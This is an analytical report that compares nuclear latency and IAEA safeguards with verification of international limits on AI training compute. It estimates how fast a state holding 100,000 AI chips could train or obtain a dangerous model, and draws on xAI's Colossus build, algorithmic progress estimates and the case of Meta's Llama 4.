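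Frequent visits help only if inspectors can tell that something is missing. They compare an operator's books with a measured inventory, but the two never agree exactly, because measurements have errors and plutonium sticks to equipment. In 2025, when Japan's reprocessing plants separated no plutonium, the difference was 3.2 kilograms, less than half a significant quantity. If Rokkasho were separating 3.2 tonnes a year, a 1 per cent error would be 32 kilograms, enough for four bombs.

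An equivalent rule for AI chips would also need a conversion time, meaning how long the owner of a given compute stock would take to get from permitted work to a dangerous model. The IAEA can base its estimate on the form of the material, but a chip inspector would have to know how many of the chips have fast connections between them, how much power they can draw, which trained models the owner already has, and how much more training those models would need to become dangerous. A run of 10^24 FLOP, which takes a thousand H100s about 29 days, could just fit between two monthly visits. Ten thousand H100s would finish it in about three days. The interval between visits would also have to shrink as algorithmic progress shortened training runs.

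Inspectors would need a reliable record of how the chips had been used since the last visit. A count alone would not reveal a forbidden training run, because the chips would still be in their racks afterward.

### Does latency protect a state?

Japan has had a large plutonium stock for decades without building a weapon or being attacked, and one proposal would have Europe copy this position in AI. But the United States has promised to defend Japan throughout that time, so the absence of an attack is weak evidence that the plutonium deters anybody. In the speech *Nuclear "Latency" and its Discontents*, Ford (2024), a former US assistant secretary of state, only hopes that China's leader, Xi Jinping, is wary of Japan's plutonium and its increasingly capable long-range weapons. He has more confidence in the example of Iran, whose closeness to a bomb seemed to make President Biden oppose an Israeli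 strike on its nuclear sites, but Israel and the United States bombed those sites six months after the speech.

In *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, Fuhrmann describes three ways latency might deter. A state can threaten to build nuclear weapons if another state attacks it, as the Yugoslav general did. It can warn that it would arm itself during a war and strike back later. It can also leave its rivals unsure whether it already has a bomb. But deterrence also needs reassurance. Fuhrmann quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who pointed out that a threat to shoot someone if they take another step works only with an implied promise not to shoot if they stop. A latent state that appears to be building a bomb anyway breaks that promise, and its rivals have less to lose by attacking.

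Fuhrmann takes a middle position between scholars who doubt that latency brings security and those who think it can replace an arsenal. *Influence without Arms*, the book that contains the chapter, presents statistical and historical evidence that latency can deter but can also provoke conflict and arms races. Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark are more sceptical. Their statistical study, *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017), found that latent states gained few of the security benefits usually associated with nuclear weapons.

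Tristan Volpe's *Leveraging Latency* (2023) is about bargaining rather than deterrence. A state that uses its nuclear programme to win concessions has to threaten to continue and promise to stop if it gets what it wants. Nobody believes the threat if the state is far from a bomb, or the promise if it is very close to one. Volpe therefore expects a state to have the most bargaining power in between, and supports this with case histories of American allies and adversaries.

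These findings conflict less than they seem to, because an ability that wins concessions from an ally might not stop an enemy from attacking. The statistics are also hard to interpret. There are only a few dozen latent states to compare, and states with dangerous neighbours have more reason to seek latency, so latent states may get into more conflicts because of where they are, whatever effect latency has.

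Ford also draws on the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, an American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. The report accepted that no international guard could stop a country from seizing the nuclear plants on its own territory. Protection would come from similar plants in other countries, which could use them to offset a breakout by building their own weapons. Their response time would be the time they needed to do so. Ford doubts that this would keep a world without nuclear weapons stable, but agrees with the report that states have to be deterred from arming because technical barriers alone will not stop them.

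### The exposed period

The attacks on Iran gave new urgency to a question for Japan and South Korea: what could their enemies do after either country visibly decided to arm, but before it had a weapon? The Korea Economic Institute calls this gap the "window of vulnerability". Its length is a subtraction:

exposed period = time to a usable weapon − detection time

If Japan took two years to build a plutonium weapon and China discovered the project after three months, Japan would be exposed for the remaining 21 months. If Japan could build a uranium weapon in six months and China again discovered the project after three, Japan would be exposed for only three months. An enemy would have to respond within that period.

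A government could shorten the exposed period by leaving the most visible work until last. Research on explosives and electronics is easier to hide than the removal of plutonium from a store under IAEA inspection. If Japan finished that research in secret before moving the plutonium, it might be exposed for only a few weeks, close to the IAEA's conversion time. But a first bomb might not end the danger. An arsenal that could survive an attack would need something like submarines with ballistic missiles, which would take far longer.

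South Korea would be exposed for longer, because its nuclear agreement with the United States restricts the production of fissile material. Hecker estimates it would need more than two years for the material alone. Its government is negotiating changes to the agreement so that it can enrich uranium for submarines. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment thinks South Korea may be ahead of Japan in weapons research and suggests the two could combine South Korean expertise with Japanese material.

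Panda expects China and Russia to start with measures such as cyberattacks, and thinks they might not use force if the United States still offered some nuclear protection. Hecker worries that North Korea could draw Russia in, and that China would be furious at any sign of a Japanese bomb. These are the judgments of a few American specialists, not evidence of Chinese or Russian plans. They also suggest a problem for Japan and South Korea, which are most likely to seek nuclear weapons if they lose faith in American protection, when the exposed period would be most dangerous.

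In Japan, the exposed period could begin before any technical work. Johnson (2026), in *Japan 'cannot avoid' nuclear weapons debate, defense chief Koizumi says*, reports that the government is considering whether to revise its 1967 pledge not to produce, possess or host nuclear weapons, and that the defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, called in July 2026 for a more open debate on their role in the country's defence. Other governments would see a change to the pledge immediately, and might take it as the first step towards a weapon even if Japan only meant to host American ones. In an April poll, 75 per cent wanted to keep the pledge and 21 per cent wanted to revise it.

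## A worked estimate: a state with 100,000 AI chips

Suppose a state holds 100,000 H100-equivalents in working data centres, much as Japan holds its plutonium, and decides to train a dangerous model. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had 103,000 at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million two years later. The state would have far fewer chips than the leading developers, but it would have no customers to serve, whereas OpenAI used about half of its capacity for inference in 2025.

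### The time for one training run

The length of a run is its total FLOP divided by the product of the number of chips, their peak speed and their utilisation. If each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and utilisation is 40 per cent, 100,000 chips perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit that Scher and colleagues propose, takes 25,000 seconds, or about seven hours. The table gives the times for larger runs and for stocks ten times smaller and larger.

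| Training run | Total FLOP | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 1,000,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed limit | 10^24 | 3 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | 4.2 × 10^24 | 12 days | 29 hours | 3 hours |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI, 2026) | 5.8 × 10^24 | 17 days | 40 hours | 4 hours |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 61 days | 6 days | 15 hours |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, 2025) | 6.6 × 10^25 | 6 months | 19 days | 2 days |
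| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025) | 1.5 × 10^26 | 14 months | 43 days | 4 days |
| Grok 4 (xAI, 2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 4 years | 145 days | 14 days |
| Trend for December 2026 | 5 × 10^27 | 40 years | 4 years | 145 days |

Most of the training compute figures come from a database kept by Epoch AI, which grades its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative and the others as likely. The figure for Claude Opus 4, also speculative, comes from a separate Epoch AI list of models above 10^25 FLOP. Epoch can calculate training compute from the hardware and the length of the run, if the developer discloses them, or from the size of the model and its training data. When a developer discloses very little, Epoch often infers the compute from benchmark scores. That method was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average when checked against models whose training compute was known.

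The last row is extrapolated from Grok 4, which Epoch AI still lists as the largest known training run, because Epoch has no estimates for the leading closed models of 2026. Epoch's *Trends in AI* reports that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, seventeen months of growth after Grok 4's release in July 2025 gives about 5 × 10^27 FLOP. Actual runs may be much smaller. GPT-5, released a month after Grok 4, scored slightly higher on Epoch's index of general capability with about an eighth of the computation.

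Developers use the same formula in reverse to plan their runs. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the developers of this Korean-language model had 512 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips for about 70 days, and chose a design to fit the FLOP these could supply. A B200 is a little over twice as fast as an H100, so at 40 per cent utilisation their budget would have been nearly 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Even this small cluster could exceed the proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP within a month, so under that limit inspectors would have almost no time to catch a state with 100,000 chips after it began a run.

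Forty per cent is a fairly optimistic utilisation. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training by Chinese companies, partly because the export version of the H100 has slower memory and connections. At 15 per cent, the 145-day run would take 386 days. Training at lower numerical precision would shorten the run, since it raises the chip's peak speed by about half in the paper's figures.

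### From one run to a finished model

A developer doesn't know which design, data and settings will work best, so it runs many smaller experiments before the final training run. It may also train models that it never releases. To find out how much computation this takes, Denain and Wu compared three companies' spending on computing for research and development with the estimated cost of the final training runs of their released models. The spending figures for the two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, came from stock-market filings.

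Companies pay for chips by the hour, so a share of their chip spending is roughly the same share of chip time. Dividing 145 days by that share gives the time the state would need if it divided its chip time as the companies do.

| Developer | Final runs as a share of spending | Time for the whole project |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9.6 per cent | 4.1 years |
| Z.ai | 12.3 per cent | 3.2 years |
| MiniMax | 22.6 per cent | 1.8 years |

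These times are probably too long for a state with a single aim. The companies' research budgets also covered work on other products and later models. A follower can skip many of the experiments by learning from published papers, or from knowing that something is possible. Denain and Wu expected followers to devote a larger share to final runs for this reason. MiniMax's share fits that expectation but Z.ai's does not, and even MiniMax's falls to about 12 per cent if its video models are left out of the final runs. Three companies are too few to show whether the expectation holds for followers in general.

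The state could also do many of its experiments before it broke out, just as Japan could finish its research on explosives before it moved any plutonium. Small runs look like ordinary research, and an agreement that limited only large runs would permit them. Outsiders might then see only the final 145 days of a project that had taken years.

Denain and Wu's figures already include post-training in the final run, but it makes the run longer than a simple division suggests. In reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, the model attempts practice problems and learns from the results. Producing the attempts is inference, which uses chips less efficiently. Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20 per cent utilisation for this stage in their main text, and a lower range in their appendix. If a fifth of the 5 × 10^26 FLOP went on reinforcement learning at 10 per cent utilisation, and the rest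 on pre-training at 40 per cent, each stage would take 116 days and the whole run 231.

Failures would add more time. If a fault forced the state to start again halfway through a 145-day run, it would need 217 days. A completed run can also produce a model that is worse than hoped. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI thought its very large GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI then chose a smaller final run for GPT-5, while its spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion a year. An observer who saw only the final run would have thought OpenAI was cutting back.

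All these figures assume that the chips already have power and fast connections, and that the state has the data and engineers to use them.

### How quickly the requirement falls

Algorithmic progress shortens the run without any new chips. If better methods and data cut the necessary computation to a third each year, a run that takes 145 days now would take 48 days after one year and 16 after two.

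Threefold a year is a common estimate of algorithmic progress, but estimates vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of about three to four times a year, including a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two to six times, citing a 2024 study. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho finds published estimates from 1.1 to 300 times a year. His own best guess, which includes post-training, is about tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50 times. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates 1.6 times for models of fixed size trained on a fixed amount of data. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, which proposed the 10^24 limit, estimates 16 to 60 times for reaching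 a level of capability that another model has already reached.

| Yearly gain | Source of the estimate | 145-day run after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | Gundlach | 90 days | 57 days |
| 3 times | Common estimate | 48 days | 16 days |
| 10 times | Ho's best guess | 14 days | 35 hours |
| 16 to 60 times | MIRI | 2 to 9 days | 1 to 14 hours |

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. MIRI's method finds the model that has reached a given capability with the least computation so far, and tracks how that minimum falls. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* objects that the result depends on a few starting models, such as Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used extra chips to make up for inefficient methods. Later models then look like huge improvements by comparison.

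The estimated saving in computation depends heavily on which earlier model is the starting point, as the first table shows. Kimi K2.5 scored about the same as Grok 4 on Epoch's index less than seven months later, with roughly a ninetieth of the computation. GPT-5 was far more efficient than Grok 4, so the saving relative to GPT-5 is only elevenfold, and Kimi K2.5 scored slightly lower. Using direct comparisons of this kind, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found yearly reductions ranging from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold, and called the method unreliable.

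A catch-up rate is the right one for a state that wants to match an existing model, even if some of the gain comes from avoiding the original developer's waste. A state trying to surpass every existing model can't count on such savings. It also can't count on distillation, since no stronger model exists to learn from.

Some of the gains may also depend on the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM. According to Ho's summary, the Transformer was about 6 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16, and extending the trend to 10^23 gives a gain of over 20,000. This is a long extrapolation, since no experiment was larger than 10^18 FLOP. If it holds, a large part of past progress came from a couple of inventions that helped more as runs grew. Any state can already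 use those inventions, so it would need new ones to keep up the historical rate of progress. A small hidden cluster might gain less from new inventions than 100,000 chips would.

Developers' own reports give a rough check. *Kimi K3* (2026), the technical report on a Moonshot AI model from July 2026, states that the company's improvements made training about 2.5 times as efficient as it was for Kimi K2, released a year earlier. This is close to the common estimate, but a company is not a neutral judge of its own product, and the figure may miss gains in post-training.

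Progress also changes what the state should do. The four-year run in the first table is one that no sensible planner would start, because a rival who began later with better methods would finish sooner. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worth starting, for much the same reason. For a fixed stock of chips, the best delay is the one that gives the smallest total:

total time = wait + (run time today ÷ yearly gain^wait), with times in years

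If training methods become three times as efficient each year, the state would finish soonest by waiting 16 months and then training for 11, which takes 27 months instead of 48. If they become ten times as efficient each year, it should wait nearly a year and train for five months. The state would break no rule while it waited, so an observer might have only the 11 or five months of training to notice a run. The calculation assumes that other developers continue to improve their methods and that the state can learn them. A worldwide halt to AI research would remove much of the reason to wait.

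### Matching a model that already exists

The choice of end point can change a breakout time more than a tenfold error in the number of chips would. Suppose the state wants a model that can break into computer networks as well as the best existing ones. OpenAI reports on its launch page for *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scores 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, but the size of its training run is not public. A run the size of GPT-5's would take the state 19 days, while a run on the trend line would take four years. This uncertainty about the target is far larger than the uncertainty about utilisation.

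The state might not have to train the model at all, because some developers publish their models' weights. Anybody can download, customise and run these open-weight models on their own systems (Axios, *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026). Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. If that lag continued, the state could expect to download a model of similar general capability in less time than the 145-day training run would take. Training its own would make sense mainly if it needed the capability sooner, or expected developers to stop publishing weights.

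The lag in hacking or biology may differ from the four-month average for general capability. An agreement that banned dangerous training would probably also ban publishing dangerous weights, but weights that are already public can't be recalled. Scher and colleagues' proposal would stop large new training runs but let people keep using existing AI, which is safe only if existing models are not yet dangerous.

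An open-weight model that falls short of the target still saves most of the work, because the state could skip pre-training and begin with post-training on the skill it wanted. If post-training took 10^25 FLOP, more than the estimated total for training Kimi K2.5, 100,000 chips running at 10 per cent utilisation would finish in 12 days. That amount is only an illustration, because nobody has published a reliable figure for how much post-training turns a capable model into a dangerous one. The state would also need suitable practice problems and a way to grade the answers. These are easier to produce for hacking, where a program either breaks in or doesn't, than for biology, where checking an answer may take weeks in a laboratory.

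If the published model is already dangerous enough, the state only has to install it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which SemiAnalysis lists as being in a four-bit format. At half a byte each, they occupy about 1,400 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 18 chips could just hold one copy. If the state used 32 chips per copy, to leave memory for processing requests, it could run about 3,000 copies at once, and each could handle many requests. Moonshot AI's model card for *Kimi K3* lists a single Dell server with newer Nvidia chips as able to run it.

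In this case, breakout time is only the days the state needs to download the weights and set up its servers, and the size of its chip stock affects only how many copies it can run. Even a limit as low as 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities would only narrowly prevent the state from running a hidden copy of Kimi K3, because 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, slightly too little for the weights. A smaller model would fit easily.

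Algorithmic progress eventually lets smaller groups reach the same capabilities. At Ho's tenfold yearly rate, a training run that takes 100,000 chips 19 days today would take 1,000 chips just as long in two years. Ho gives biological weapons as an example. Soon after the best models can help novices make them, actors with far fewer chips could train such models themselves. An agreement based on the breakout time of states with large stocks would then cover too few actors.

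### Reaching AI that automates AI research

The other commonly used end point is a model that can take over AI research. No existing model shows how much training compute this would take, so the calculation has no reliable figure to start from. If it took ten times the trend-line run, or 5 × 10^28 FLOP, the state's chips would need 40 years with today's methods. If methods became ten times more efficient each year and the state delayed training by the optimal amount, it would need about two years and five months, including the delay. The second figure depends almost entirely on research done by others.

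An AI model that did part of the research could also speed up the rest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) examines when this speedup would become self-sustaining for a developer with a fixed number of chips and human researchers, like the state in this example. In the paper's model, greater capability lets AI do more research tasks, and greater efficiency lets the same chips do more work on the tasks AI can already do.

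AI's efficiency and the range of tasks it can do both have to improve fast enough for progress to accelerate by itself. If AI needed very little compute but still couldn't do some essential tasks, the human researchers doing them would limit the pace of research. If AI could do nearly all the tasks but became no more efficient, the state would have to spread its fixed stock of chips across more and more work. Tadepalli measures each kind of improvement by its returns, meaning how many times it doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Both returns have to be above 1 because each discovery is harder to make than the last.

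Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, based on recent trends. The 95 per cent intervals are wide (0.60 to 8.22 and 0.45 to 2.52), so either condition could fail. When Tadepalli ran the model many times with inputs drawn from their plausible ranges, progress became self-sustaining in 49 per cent of runs.

If it did, dividing a fixed amount of work by the number of chips would give far too long a breakout time, because the amount of work required would fall as the state progressed. Other governments might see months of slow progress followed by a sudden acceleration, and a response planned around the average pace would come too late. If it didn't, the state would still be limited by its number of chips and would probably stay behind developers with seventeen times as many chips.

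The model may be too favourable to the state because it counts only the chips that run automated researchers. The state would also need the same 100,000 chips for experiments and training runs. Dividing research among many copies also has limits. Phil Trammell, in a July 2026 report listed under Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, argues that the difficulty of splitting up work and recombining the results could hold back even millions of virtual researchers.

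The largest uncertainty in Tadepalli's result is again the rate of efficiency progress, since existing estimates of it differ by a factor of ten. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of rates became self-sustaining, while 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth did.

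## xAI: how long it took a new company to build a cluster and a leading model

xAI, an AI company that Elon Musk founded in 2023, started with none of the working chips, data or engineers that the state in the worked estimate had from the first day. It released a model that ranked with the best in the world 23 months later. Building its first cluster of 100,000 chips took only four of those months. Outsiders can date most of the steps because xAI worked openly and its later owner, SpaceX, had to publish a prospectus before selling shares.

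### Twenty-three months to Grok 3

Musk registered xAI in Nevada in March 2023 and announced it on 12 July. Metz and McBride (2023) reported in *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft* that its staff came from companies at the forefront of AI. According to DIGIT's *Elon Musk Launches New Artificial Intelligence Startup, xAI*, the 12-member founding team had contributed to models including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the new company started with engineers who had already built leading models.

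The first model, Grok-1, came out in November 2023, less than four months after the announcement. In xAI's own tests, it scored above GPT-3.5 and below GPT-4, which was then eight months old. Musk wrote in July 2024 that Grok 2 had trained on about 24,000 H100s rented from Oracle, so the engineers had more than a year of practice before they had a large cluster of their own.

Work on that cluster, called Colossus, began in Memphis in May 2024. In a post on 2 September, quoted by Fortune (2024), Musk announced that 100,000 H100s were online after 122 days. NVIDIA (2024), which supplied the chips and the network, says training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. According to xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, doubling the cluster took 92 days. The other dates in the table come from Musk's posts and the release of Grok 3.

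| Step | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting out the building and installing 100,000 chips | May to 1 September 2024 | 122 days |
| First rack to start of training | July 2024 | 19 days |
| Pre-training Grok 3 | 22 July 2024 to 3 January 2025 at the longest | Up to 165 days |
| Post-training and testing | 3 January to 17 February 2025 | 45 days |
| Adding another 100,000 chips | Finished in February 2025 | 92 days |

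Construction, pre-training and post-training add up to 332 days, but xAI needed only about 290 because training started six weeks before Musk reported the full cluster online. xAI installed the second 100,000 chips while it was still developing Grok 3. Pre-training ended 124 days after the first 100,000 chips were in place, not far from the 145 days that the training-time formula gives for Grok 4 on the same number of chips.

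These counts slightly understate how long the company took. By xAI's own timeline, it reached 200,000 chips 276 days after breaking ground, which is 62 days longer than the 122-day and 92-day phases combined. Either the second phase started two months after the first ended, or the 92 days leave out some of the preparation.

An early version of Grok 3 went straight to first place on LMArena, a site where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Votes measure people's preferences more than a model's abilities, and Google retook first place in March. Still, xAI had caught up with companies that had started years earlier.

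### Electricity set the pace

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) compares the 122 days with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt data centre on an empty site. But xAI moved into the shell of an existing factory, so it did not have to put up a building. Epoch AI dates data centres from satellite images and permits. It assumes that fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network take 150 days from the completion of a roof to first operation, which makes 122 days fast but not extraordinary.

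Electricity was the harder part. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) puts the Memphis site at about 300 megawatts for roughly 230,000 chips, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip including supporting equipment. At that rate, the first 100,000 chips would have needed about 130 megawatts, but Musk said at the launch of Grok 3 that the factory originally had 15 megawatts.

xAI brought in gas generators rather than wait for the grid. gentic.news' *Colossus 1 & 2*, a weak source, says the generators totalled 420 megawatts and at first had no permits, and that a 150-megawatt substation was built in 97 days. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* says only that xAI may have installed turbines before it had permits. The supercomputing specialist Lockwood notes that the Memphis region had already exceeded US air-quality limits for three years, so the generators were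 likely to attract attention. A company that waited for permits would have taken longer.

Musk said xAI had also rented about a quarter of all the mobile cooling equipment in the United States. A rack of current AI chips uses over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre, and air alone can't carry off that much heat. Liquid flowing through metal plates on the chips absorbs the heat, and large chillers release it outdoors.

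The network took less time, perhaps because xAI bought it from NVIDIA along with the chips. A slow network lowers utilisation. NVIDIA reports that its equipment sustained 95 per cent of the possible data flow at Colossus, against 60 per cent for standard Ethernet. The comparison comes from the vendor, but it is plausible that standard Ethernet is slower. A state that had wired its chips for serving customers could therefore lose much of its training speed to a slow network.

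### What failures cost

A training run on thousands of chips normally stops when one of them fails, because the others need its results to continue. Engineers then replace the faulty part with a spare, reload the last saved copy of the weights and repeat the work done since that copy was saved.

Meta published an unusually full record of such failures in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Over 54 days, a run on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours. Meta attributed 78 per cent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The run still spent more than 90 per cent of the time on useful training, so each interruption, including the 47 planned ones, took up less than 17 minutes on average.

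If chips failed at the same rate in a cluster of 100,000, an interruption would come every half-hour. Losing 15 minutes each time would stretch a 145-day run to about 218 days. To keep the run to 160 days, the engineers would have to recover within three minutes. Nobody can do that by hand 47 times a day, so they need software that finds the faulty machine, swaps in another and restarts the run automatically. Counting chips leaves out the time it takes to write and test this software, which a team can only test properly on a large cluster.

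### How unusual was Colossus?

Most large AI data centres take far longer to build than xAI's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) covers 13 large American sites and estimates how long they take from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of power, enough for about a million homes. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, which had about 3,000 workers in July 2025, is nearer the middle of the range of build times.

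| Project | Measured to | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus, in an existing factory | First 100,000 chips | 122 days | SpaceX |
| Colossus II, in an existing warehouse | First cluster | 91 days | SpaceX |
| Colossus II | 1 gigawatt (planned) | 12 months | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI's Abilene site | 1.2 gigawatts (planned) | About 2 years | Epoch AI |
| Range across Epoch's sites | 1 gigawatt (mostly planned) | 1 to 3.6 years | Epoch AI |

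Colossus II is a rough test of how much building plans slip. xAI bought the warehouse in March 2025 and had 200 megawatts running six months later, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. Epoch expected the site to reach a gigawatt in February 2026. In June, SpaceX's prospectus listed about 1.0 gigawatt of computing power for both Memphis sites. Subtracting 300 megawatts for the first site leaves about 700 for Colossus II, or 900 with cooling and other overheads. The project had probably missed the February date, though by June it was close to a gigawatt.

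*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, based on the time xAI took to build Colossus. In its scenario, a country outside the agreement has just obtained enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and is starting to build the facilities, and the members need time to stay ahead. Four months is cautious in this case, because xAI needed another five and a half months after the build to release Grok 3. But a country whose chips are already running would not need the construction time.

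Leading clusters have also grown. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since Colossus opened. Epoch put Colossus II at 1.4 million H100-equivalents, 14 times the original cluster. A company that repeated the 122-day build today would have a cluster the size of the largest in 2024, but only one-fourteenth the size of Colossus II.

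xAI is also the case that everyone knows because it went so well. The founder of the energy data company Cleanview, which tracks around 1,000 American data centres, told Latitude Media that xAI was bringing power online faster than anyone else. The fastest of a thousand projects is a poor guide to the next one, even for the same builder. SynMax, which sells satellite monitoring, reviewed 138 data centres due to open in 2025 and found that Meta had built the fastest of them, while Meta's 11 projects on average took longer than the industry's.

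Companies that fail leave fewer records. Inflection AI, a start-up with founders from DeepMind and LinkedIn, raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 and planned a cluster of 22,000 H100s. Nine months later Microsoft hired most of its staff. Nobody has a full list of the companies and governments that set out to build a leading model, so nobody can calculate how often such an attempt could match xAI's speed. Inspectors who want a safe deadline should still use the fastest credible case, as the IAEA does when it assumes that a state has its plants ready, but forecasters who want the likely time should not.

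### More chips, and a late model

xAI's later record is a useful check on how much the cluster explains. Grok 4, which trained on about 100,000 H100-equivalents, was among the leaders in July 2025, though GPT-5 soon passed it with far less computation. xAI then built the world's largest AI data centre and fell behind.

The gap shows in the ratings of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. Its *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) gave Grok 4.6 a score of 61 in August 2026, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and two points behind the leader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The earlier Grok 4.3 had scored 38. Most of the recovery came with Grok 4.5 in July. *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026) reported that this was the first model the company trained with Cursor, a coding start-up. The timing suggests that Cursor's help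 mattered, though xAI was also changing other things. SpaceX planned to buy Cursor for $60 billion, according to The Decoder.

The recovery was brief. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reported the release of Grok 4.7 in September. A month later, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked models from Anthropic and OpenAI in the first five places on a revised index, with Google sixth. Musk conceded in November that Grok 4.8, then in testing, was not as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

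The delay of Grok 5 is the clearest sign that chips were no longer xAI's main constraint. *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, reports that Musk had planned to release the model in the first quarter of 2026 and that it was still not out in early December. Meanwhile, engineers had spent six to eight months, longer than it took to build Colossus, rewriting the software for training, reinforcement learning and inference from scratch.

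While Grok 5 was delayed, SpaceX was renting out about 325,000 chips at both Memphis sites to Anthropic. The contracts bring in $1.25 billion a month, and either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, according to the prospectus (quoted in Willison 2026). SpaceX would probably have kept more of the chips if it had thought they would help it finish Grok 5 sooner, though it may simply have wanted the money, since its AI division lost $6.4 billion in 2025.

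### What carries over to a state that already has chips

A state with 100,000 chips in one working data centre could skip the step xAI is famous for, building the data centre, because it would already have the building, power and cooling. If its chips were instead spread over several sites, or had only served customers, it might still lack the network needed to train on all of them together. It would learn how often the chips fail as a single cluster only when it first tried to train on all of them.

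Hiring is the part of xAI's experience that applies least well to a state. xAI recruited people who had built GPT-4, and later turned to an outside company for help. A state that wanted to keep its project secret could not advertise for such people, and many of them would refuse to work for it. xAI could also rent chips while it waited for its own, and it could order spare parts from the manufacturer. A state under sanctions would have to replace faulty chips from its own stock, so its cluster would shrink as the training run went on.

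A government would have some advantages over xAI. It could exempt itself from permits, take electricity from other users and order domestic companies to lend their engineers. It could also take back chips that their owner had rented out, without waiting 90 days.

xAI's dates give a wide range for such a state. If its engineers were as experienced as xAI's were in September 2024, when the cluster was complete, it could expect a leading model in about five and a half months. If it had to start by finding them, xAI's full 23 months would be a better guide, and an optimistic one for a state that could not hire from the leading companies. Both figures are for matching the best models of early 2025. To match those of late 2026, xAI itself has so far needed longer than it planned, with many times as many chips.

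## Meta and DeepSeek: why the size of a chip stock does not fix the result

In April 2025 Meta released a disappointing model despite having one of the world's largest stocks of AI chips. A few months earlier DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with a much smaller stock, had come close to the best American models. The training-time formula cannot explain the difference, because it assumes that the owner of the chips knows how to use them.

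### Meta's year without a leading model

In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, expected the company to have more than 1.3 million AI chips by the end of the year. He also predicted that its next model, Llama 4, would become the leading one, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Plans $65 Billion Infrastructure Investment During ‘Defining Year’ for AI*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents by December, roughly a tenth of the world's total and more than OpenAI rented. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That figure excludes smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

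Meta uses many of its chips to choose posts and adverts for its users. Epoch AI estimates that the company's frontier AI unit was using 996,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 606,000 to 1.6 million. Even the low end of that interval is six times the stock held by the state in the worked estimate.

Llama 4 did poorly on benchmarks, and The Decoder reports that people inside Meta accused the company of manipulating the results. A Meta executive denied that the company had trained the model on test questions, according to Fortune (2026). VentureBeat later wrote of "admissions of gaming benchmarks". The denial and the admissions could both be true, since a company can game a benchmark without training on its questions, for example by entering a specially tuned version of its model.

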